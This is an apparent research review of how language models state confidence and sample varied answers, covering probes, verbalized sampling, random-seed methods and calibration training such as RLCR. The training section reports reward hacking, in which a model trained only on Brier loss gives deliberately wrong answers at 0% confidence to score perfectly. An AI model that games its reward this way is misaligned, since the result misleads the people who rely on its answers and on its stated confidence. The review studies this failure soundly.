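Other studies find that a model's stated confidence poorly reflects the information inside the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied base and chat versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first prompted each model only to answer questions, then used a probe to predict from its activations how often it would be right in 50 attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual accuracy.

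A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. Miao and Ungar measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating confidence.

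The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two probes can rely on different activations and still predict quantities that rise and fall together. When Miao and Ungar defined the directions by the difference between high and low cases, the similarity reached 0.26, so the two signals were partly aligned. But when they compared groups of ten directions, they again found little overlap beyond chance.

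Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model had answered, so there was no answer to evaluate and no stored evaluation to retrieve. Both results can be true if a model is poor at predicting whether it will succeed but somewhat better at judging an answer once it is written.

Miao and Ungar found that the similarity fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, that prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect must come from the expectation of a combined task or from some other difference between the prompts.

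The direction for stated confidence influences what the model writes. Adding or subtracting it moved the average stated confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems between 18% and 86%. Directions taken from base models also worked in their chat versions, so post-training had not removed this part of the mechanism.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question. On maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B. The activations therefore contain usable information about accuracy, but the result doesn't show that the model can access this information on its own, because the probe was trained using known answers and the steering made the model write roughly the value the probe had predicted.

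### Knowledge of itself or of hard questions?

A probe can also succeed without detecting information specific to the model, because some questions are hard for every model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a model would fail to name something, including the entropy of 20 sampled answers, a probe on its activations and the model's judgement of whether its answer was right. All of them beat chance, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted failure better than any of them.

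*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 models from three families and found that, on average, a model's stated confidence on individual questions was only weakly associated with its own probabilities. Chat models often stated higher confidence than base models, and their stated confidence was further from their probabilities, although the association between the two was sometimes stronger. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised the stated numbers without bringing them closer to the model's probabilities. One would expect this if models produce the numbers partly by imitating a confident way of speaking.

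### Teaching a small model to report its success rate

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train the chat version of Gemma 3 4B to connect its stated confidence to its internal uncertainty. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of TriviaQA questions but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, while the best probe on its activations reached 0.837. The stated confidence of this small model therefore seems to be mostly imitation rather than a report of its internal state.

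Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli pre-registered the study, publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan included only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.

The planned version failed. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so training did little to teach the model to write any other value. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

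In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. Training on targets shuffled between questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so learning the format was not enough. The trained model almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers at 95% were right 77.1%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points.

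The targets require an answer key and teach the model to predict its success rate, not to describe its samples. Despite the paper's title, they do not measure self-consistency as a user could observe it. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it is perfectly consistent, but its target is 5%. The improvement shows that a small model can learn to state a number that carries some information about its accuracy. However, the model may have learned to recognise hard questions, and the result comes from an unplanned analysis of one model.

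### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

If stated confidence were pure imitation, it would probably not predict what the model does in another task. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four numbered options, and rated their confidence in a separate call. They then received the same questions with a fifth option to abstain, and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them.

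In all four models, stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option both predicted abstention, and each added information that the other lacked, even after the researchers accounted for question difficulty. In every model, the option probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately than stated confidence did.

As in other multiple-choice tests, the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options are its sampled distribution, here with a temperature adjustment for calibration. Their correlation with stated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4. If stated confidence were a readout of these probabilities, the correlation would be much higher, so this is some of the most direct evidence that it is not.

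The two measures may still have a common source. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in the calibrated option probabilities. On TriviaQA, the activations before the answer had played no causal role in stated confidence, but here the model had already seen the options and could begin evaluating them before it chose. The probe shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

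Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what the additional information in stated confidence reflects. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without any mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this decision better on average than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a mean AUROC difference of 0.16.

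In the four models tested without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision to abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, activations recorded right after the answer predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

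Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a measure of the model's readiness to stand by its answer. The results could also come from consistent errors in how the model evaluates its answers. If it overrates an answer when it states its confidence, it will probably overrate it again when it decides whether to commit. In either case, low stated confidence predicts that the model would withdraw its answer better than it predicts that the answer is wrong.

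## How much spread can prompting recover from a collapsed model?

A collapsed model can often describe a distribution that it can't sample from, so several groups have tried to get varied answers by changing only the prompt, which doesn't require access to the model's weights.

| Method | Procedure | Source of the variation | Calls for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | The model lists several answers with probabilities | The list, or a program that draws from it | 20, with five answers per list |
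| Prompt perturbation | A program changes the question's wording and the order of the options between calls | The changes to the prompt | 100 |
| Supplied random number | A program puts a new random number in each prompt, and the model converts it to an answer | The program | 100 |
| String Seed of Thought | The model writes a random string and converts it to an answer | The random draws that produce the string | 100, with longer responses |
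| Verbalized rejection sampling | A program proposes a random answer, and the model accepts or rejects it | Both the program and the model | About 140 for a 70/30 target |

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around typicality bias, a preference for familiar text that they blame for collapse. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can then keep all five or have a program draw one according to the written probabilities. In one of their examples, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06, which add up to 0.47. The program has to rescale them to sum to 1, so it would pick the joke at 0.15 in 32% of draws.

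The method relies on the argument that even a fully collapsed model can write a spread of answers in a single response. When asked for one US state, the model always gives the most common answer, such as California. A plain list can also include Ohio but gives both states equal weight, while a list with probabilities can give California more weight.

An ordinary call returns one poem, so 30 poems take 30 calls. Asking for a list of five poems per call reduces that to six calls, though the model still has to write all 30 poems. Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality falls if the lists are too long.

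### Gains in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each prompt. To measure diversity, they converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the average similarity between pairs. A diversity score of 0% means all the responses are equivalent. The table gives averages across models.

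| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| One response after reasoning | 12.2% | 23.2% | 39.9% |
| Five responses | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |
| Five responses with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8% | 38.2% | 62.9% |

Verbalized sampling made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. But asking for a plain list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of this gain.

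Human ratings suggest that asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, increases diversity more than asking for a plain list. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with ordinary prompting, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. The pattern was similar for poems, but for jokes the plain list did nearly as well as verbalized sampling.

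The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller models also lost more quality when they had to write lists.

Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with a base model using Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30% throughout post-training, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

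The score measures how different the poems are from each other. A model could reach 30% with poems that the base model would rarely write, so the result doesn't mean that the method recovered two thirds of the base model's distribution.

Varied outputs can be useful even if they don't match any particular distribution. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths problems with each prompting method, then trained small models on the problems. The small models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems from ordinary prompts, but rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and to 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling.

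### Are the written probabilities right?

The diversity score doesn't use the probabilities the model writes, so greater diversity isn't evidence that those probabilities are right. The score would be the same if the model wrote "0.9" next to its most unusual poem.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". They collected 100 answers per question and compared how often each answer came up with how often it appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pre-training text. The KL divergence from this reference was 14.4 with ordinary prompting, 4.3 with plain lists and 3.5 with verbalized sampling. The share of correct answers that came up at least once rose from 10% with ordinary prompting to 64% with plain lists and 67% with verbalized sampling. About 96% of the answers on the lists were correct, compared with 100% for ordinary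 prompting.

This test also does not use the written probabilities. Each call produced 20 answers, so if every list contained 20 different answers, no answer could make up more than 5% of the total, however common it was in the reference. The lower divergence therefore mostly shows that the lists covered more different answers.

The test on US states did use the written probabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten responses, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, so by Pinsker's inequality the TV distance was at most 0.25. With ordinary prompting, the model answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly 5%.

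The result is impressive, but it comes from one question, and averaging ten responses may have removed errors that a single response would contain. The reference measures how often each state appears in web text, which is only a stand-in for how often a base model would name it when asked for a state. Claude could also have used its knowledge of which states are large or famous, rather than anything it learned about how often they appear in text.

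Opinion surveys provide better evidence because the model's written probabilities can be compared with real people's answers. Jang and colleagues tried verbalized sampling on their 100 Pew questions and found an average total variation distance of 0.23 from people's answers. Their own prompt asking for a distribution did about as well (0.22), while pooling persona answers gave twice the distance (0.46).

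The method barely helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Arabi and colleagues tested, because the probabilities the model wrote were about as wrong as its samples.

In some applications, the written probabilities may not matter much. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies for the second person and a program chose one. The two designs that worked best were a weighted draw from five replies and an equal-chance draw from a list whose length the model chose. Both produced donations closer to those of real people than ordinary prompting did.

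### Changing the prompt between calls

A single distribution is not enough for simulations in which each person has to give an answer and then act on it. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the prompt between calls. A program randomly chose one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona description, whose content stayed the same. This gave 36 possible prompts, but each persona still needed only one call, as in ordinary persona sampling.

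On the 100 Pew questions, the TV distance for GPT-4o's pooled answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In further tests on 13 of the questions, changing the order alone gave 60% of the improvement and rephrasing alone gave 56%. Together they gave almost all of it, so moving the persona description added nothing. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words gave only 13%.

Jang and colleagues then tested whether the method works by making each persona's answers more varied. When they reran their earlier repeated-call test on 20 questions with the changing prompts, the average entropy of a persona's answers rose from 0.15 to 0.56 nats, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five options. Accuracy tended to improve more on questions where entropy rose more, with a correlation of 0.73. Each additional nat predicted a TV distance 0.27 lower.

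This relationship doesn't show that the added variety is realistic, because almost any variety lowers a collapsed model's TV distance from the real answers. Suppose the real answers to a question are split 10/20/20/40/10 over five options, and every simulated person chooses the fourth, which gives a TV distance of 0.60. If the simulated people chose at random, the distance would fall to 0.20, even though their answers would contain no information about opinions.

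Three other tests suggest that the added variety is not just noise:

- Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. Pure noise would have made the two groups more alike.
- The gap between the two groups matched the real gap more closely. Its correlation with the gap in the Pew data rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and it had the right direction on 76% of questions instead of 64%.
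- The pooled answers moved towards the distribution that the same model wrote when asked to describe public opinion. For Qwen3 8B, the distance between them fell from 0.51 to 0.29, while the pooled answers' distance from an even spread was 0.36.

The second test used only 25 questions, so the better match in direction is a difference of only three questions. The third test is more convincing because random answers would have been closest to the even spread.

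The method can also make results worse. On eight questions with two options, Qwen2.5 7B's TV distance rose from 0.15 to 0.22. The procedure doesn't ensure that different prompts produce answers in the right proportions. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, about 30% of the prompts have to lead the model to answer B, and the user has no way to arrange that.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found this weakness when they tested a similar method on targets given in the prompt, using 50 paraphrases and shuffled options. DeepSeek R1 did well when all options were supposed to be equally likely, but worse when one was supposed to be more likely than the others.

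### Supplying a random number

A model can turn a stated probability into a random choice if a program provides the randomness. The methods above never require the model to do this.

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.8317. The model assigns numbers below 0.7 to A and the rest to B, so it answers B. Over many calls, about 70% of the numbers will be below 0.7, so the answers will follow the target as long as the model does this arithmetic correctly.

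Gu and colleagues found that large enough models do this reliably. In one example, Qwen3 32B received the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose purple.

For random digits from 0 to 9, the four Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test, and the two smaller ones failed. All four had the same p-value, 0.23, probably because they converted the same numbers correctly. Sampling from a normal distribution takes harder arithmetic, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed.

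If the user already knows the target, the program could make the draw itself. A supplied number is more useful when the model must work out the probabilities from the situation, such as when it chooses a move in a game.

A model that can run code could generate the number itself. But when Gemini models wrote code that called Python's random number generator, Gu and colleagues found that the results barely varied between calls, probably because each call started the generator from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

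### Inventing a number or a string

Having the model make up its own random number doesn't work, because the number's bias carries over to the answers. In Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test, GPT-4o never wrote a number above 0.7, so it never answered B. Gu and colleagues saw a similar failure when models chose their own seeds for a random number algorithm. The models could follow the algorithm but favoured certain seeds.

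Misaki and Akiba had the model write a long random string instead, an approach they call String Seed of Thought. The model then chooses how to convert the string into an answer. It often adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division. For a 70/30 split between A and B, the model could divide by 10 and let remainders of 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B. The codes in "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which sum to 243, so the remainder is 3 and the answer is A. With "k7V", the sum is 248, so the remainder is 8 and the answer is B.

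A string can work where a single number fails because the biases of its characters partly cancel out. Suppose a model simulates a fair coin by writing a string and adding up its character codes, with an even sum meaning heads and an odd sum meaning tails. If each character has an odd code 70% of the time, independently of the others, a one-character string gives heads 30% of the time and a five-character string gives heads 49.5% of the time.

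Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for independent characters. They also prove that suitable hash functions, which scramble the whole string into a number, can produce nearly even results when each character depends on the earlier ones. The second proof requires every character to have some minimum chance of appearing at each position, so it doesn't cover a model that always writes the same string. Such a model will always give the same answer, however random the string looks.

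Misaki and Akiba had five models make 100 choices for each target distribution, and repeated this ten times. One target was heads 30% and tails 70%. Another had nine options, with 36% for one and 8% for each of the others. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, multiplied by 1,000. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

| Model | 30/70, ordinary prompt | 30/70, random string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, random string |
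|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 111 | 4 | 297 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ 32B | 110 | 2 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70 | 2 | 138 | 18 |

A standard pseudo-random number generator scored 2 on the first target and 14 on the second, so QwQ and DeepSeek R1 were close to perfect. GPT-4o improved a lot but was still biased. Its total variation distance on the 30/70 target fell from 0.30 to 0.11, while chance alone would give about 0.04 over 100 calls.

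The ordinary prompt also had the models reason before they answered, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test, giving DeepSeek R1 a new random string generated by a program also improved its choices. The model's own strings worked better than the program's on uneven targets, perhaps because it could process them more easily.

The method also made an LLM harder to exploit at rock-paper-scissors, though the game results do not name DeepSeek R1 as the model. When the LLM used random strings, ten strong programs averaged a score near zero against it, even though they could see the history of moves and it could not. With only an instruction to vary its moves, it lost on average.

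For open-ended requests, the random string helps the model choose an item from a list or fill in parts of a template. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.7 distinct answers in eight responses with an ordinary prompt and 6.2 with the string. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.6 distinct answers and slightly higher usefulness scores than the string method.

Misaki and Akiba argue that long reasoning improves the strings. In one experiment, they turned off random sampling and had a model write 100 strings in sequence, with the earlier ones in the prompt. The strings were more complex when the model reasoned for longer. But this doesn't show that the strings would be random across separate calls. With random sampling off and an identical prompt, the model would start with the same string every time, however complex it was.

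The method often fails in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters because they make mistakes in the conversion. Larger models can fail by taking a shortcut. QwQ, for example, sometimes used only the first character of its string, which was often the same.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapted rejection sampling, a classical technique. A program proposes an answer by flipping a fair coin. The prompt gives the model the target distribution, the coin's distribution and the proposed answer, and the model accepts or rejects that answer. If the model rejects it, the program proposes another.

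If the target probability of A is *p*, the model should accept each answer with probability equal to that answer's target probability divided by the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. With a 70/30 target, it should always accept A and should accept B with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 proposals, the model accepts all of the roughly 500 that are A and about 214 of the 500 that are B. The accepted answers are then 70% A and 30% B, and each takes 1.4 calls on average.

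The model still has to choose at random, since it should accept B only 43% of the time, but errors in this choice have a smaller effect on the result. If the model accepts B 30% of the time instead, the final share of A is 77% rather than 70%, so a 13-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 7-point error in the share. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the procedure is less biased than direct sampling.

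The experiment covered 101 target probabilities, from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 samples for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average total variation distance fell from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06 with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03.

The wording of the target also mattered. With direct sampling, Llama's distance was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, but 0.12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes in the best order. The same wording was best for GPT-4.1 nano, but DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each did best with a different one. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help GPT-4.1 nano or Qwen2.5 72B.

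### Temperature and draws in sequence

Raising the temperature is simpler than any of these methods, but it usually recovers less spread. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, a temperature of 1.5 gave about 15% of the improvement that changing the prompts did. Arabi and colleagues chose the best temperature for each target by comparing the samples with the correct distribution, which users normally can't do. Even so, the small model's excess TV fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. Verbalized sampling, which needs a model that can write accurate probabilities, lowered it only to 0.52.

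Temperature is more useful in creative writing, where many responses are acceptable and they don't need to appear in exact proportions. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that verbalized sampling gave a better combination of diversity and quality than ordinary prompting. Users can combine verbalized sampling with temperature changes.

Another option is to show the model its earlier answers so that it can balance them. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced digits in fairly even proportions when the prompt contained all its previous draws. But it tended to avoid digits close to the last one, so the draws were not independent. When the prompt contained only the last draw, the model tended to jump back and forth between 7 and 1 or 2. The method is also slow because the calls have to run one after another.

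Asking for all the draws in one response avoids the wait. In Jang and colleagues' tests, writing two answers instead of one cut GPT-4o's error by at least half on three of four targets, and with ten answers, its proportions nearly matched all four targets. But GPT-4o wrote its lists in almost the same order every time, so a user who needs one unpredictable answer can't just take the first item.

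## Can training make stated probabilities calibrated?

A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on a model's stated confidence, so several groups have added a scoring rule that does. Models trained this way are much less overconfident on questions like those in their training. The improvement is smaller on new kinds of questions, and the training does not reward models for varying their sampled answers.

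### A reward for accuracy and honesty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss:

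$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. With the expected Brier loss derived earlier, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

An honest report makes the last term zero and leaves *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. The table shows the expected rewards when A is right 70% of the time and B 30%.

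| Response | Correctness only | Brier loss only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stated at 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| A, stated at 99% | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| B, stated at 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model is trained only to minimize Brier loss, its best policy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its Brier score became perfect and its accuracy fell to zero.

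Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss causes a similar problem. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, reporting *p* honestly earns *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) on average, using natural logarithms. When the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, this comes to −0.07, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0%, which earns 0. The same is true whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

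Under the logarithmic loss, a larger bonus for right answers shrinks this range but can't eliminate it. As *p* rises from zero, the expected penalty grows at a rate of log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which has no upper limit. With a bonus of 5 points, for example, the model would still prefer the wrong answer when its best answer had less than about a 2% chance of being right. The expected Brier loss grows at a rate of 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough.

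Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the logarithmic loss almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the one trained with the Brier loss was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. However, the prompt had offered the invalid answer as an alternative to guessing. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic loss did not learn to do this, and it was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the one trained with the Brier loss.

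### Results for RLCR

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

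| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, plus a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

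RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also slightly outperformed a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. In the same experiment with Qwen3 8B, however, the expected calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. Asking the model trained only for right answers to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the discussion.

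When a model states one confidence number per answer, its numbers can also be inconsistent across answers. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers in separate calls should add up to no more than 100%, so it shouldn't state 70% for Paris in one call and 60% for Lyon in the next. The RLCR model's confidences added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but often to more than 100% on other questions.

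### From one number to a distribution

A model can avoid such contradictions by writing all the probabilities together. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompted models to reason step by step, list the possible answers and give them probabilities that sum to 1. For open questions, the prompt allowed fewer than five candidates and required "None of the above" as one of them, so that a model could assign some probability to answers it had not listed. The most probable candidate counted as the model's answer.

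They compared this prompt with two others, one for a single answer and its confidence, and one for two guesses and a confidence for each. They then trained smaller models with each prompt. The reward for a distribution was the RLCR reward for its most probable answer, or −1 if the probabilities did not sum to 1. The table gives the ECE, averaged over three multiple-choice sets and two open ones.

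| Model | Questions | One answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | Multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | Open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | Multiple choice | 0.318 | 0.261 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | Open | 0.254 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

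The distribution prompt had the lowest error in every row, with little change in accuracy. For Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions, the distribution prompt without training gave a lower error than training with either of the other prompts.

Much of this benefit arises because probabilities that must sum to 1 leave less room for a very high number on the top answer. When Wang, Ma and Liu dropped this requirement and had a program rescale the numbers instead, Qwen3 4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions was even lower, at 0.145. But the rescaled numbers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so having the model make its own probabilities sum to 1 had some value.

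Lower stated confidences worsen calibration on easy questions. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a medical exam, and its ECE rose from 0.053 when it stated a single confidence to 0.073 when it stated a distribution. The method also needs questions with several plausible answers. On olympiad maths problems, where it is hard to list alternatives to a calculated result, asking for a distribution lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, though training restored it.

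More seriously, the reward scores only the top probability. A model that gives Paris 70% and Lyon 30% gets the same reward as one that gives Paris 70% and Toulouse 30%, even if Toulouse is never right. Training still improved Qwen3 4B's whole distributions a little. On MedXpertQA, the hardest multiple-choice set, their Brier score (on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2) fell from 1.190 to 1.124. But that is still worse than an even spread over the options, which uses no information about the answer and always scores below 1.

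Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, closed this gap by scoring every confidence the model states. They trained Qwen3 8B to list three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average Brier loss over the three confidences. The expected reward is highest when the model lists the three most probable answers and states a calibrated probability for each.

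Puri and colleagues' multi-answer version of RLCR worked well on a medical task in which several diagnoses could count as right. The ECE over all listed answers was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for a model trained only to list right answers. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the ECE for the top answer was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 from ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A calibrated model's confidences would have summed to less than 0.3 on average. Puri and colleagues had allowed totals below 1, but the model did not learn to produce them. Their format had no "None of the above" entry to hold the remaining probability.

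### Numbers that stay bunched

A habit of stating high confidence can survive training because reinforcement learning only scores what a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three models before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems, and their stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

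RLCR lowered Qwen3 8B's calibration error, but the model still wrote few different confidence values for each question, and its confidence did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones during training. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The mathematics of the update explains why. Let π<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model writes confidence value *i*, *u*<sub>i</sub> the average reward for writing it, and *J* the average reward over all values. Training changes the score of value *i* in proportion to

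$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "30%" in the other. Writing "30%" gets a much higher reward, but its update is only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote each value half the time, the update would be about 0.11, or 25 times as large.

Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add a supervised training stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right responses and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target still equals the 60% success rate. They then choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns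 to write the target confidence after both right and wrong responses, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original reduced the average ECE on eight sets of maths problems from 0.145 to 0.086. The AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and accuracy rose by about two points. Average calibration and discrimination also improved for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning reduced the ECE on new kinds of question, but made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

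### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. Training samples several responses to each prompt. It rewards the first confidence for being close to the share of those responses that are correct, and the second for being close to the correctness of its own response.

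The early number is therefore a prediction of the model's success rate based only on the question. In theory, the same number would be best if it were scored against the correctness of a single response, because squared error is lowest, on average, at the mean. But a single response is a noisier target than an average of several. If the success rate is 70%, single outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.46, while averages of 16 responses have one of about 0.11.

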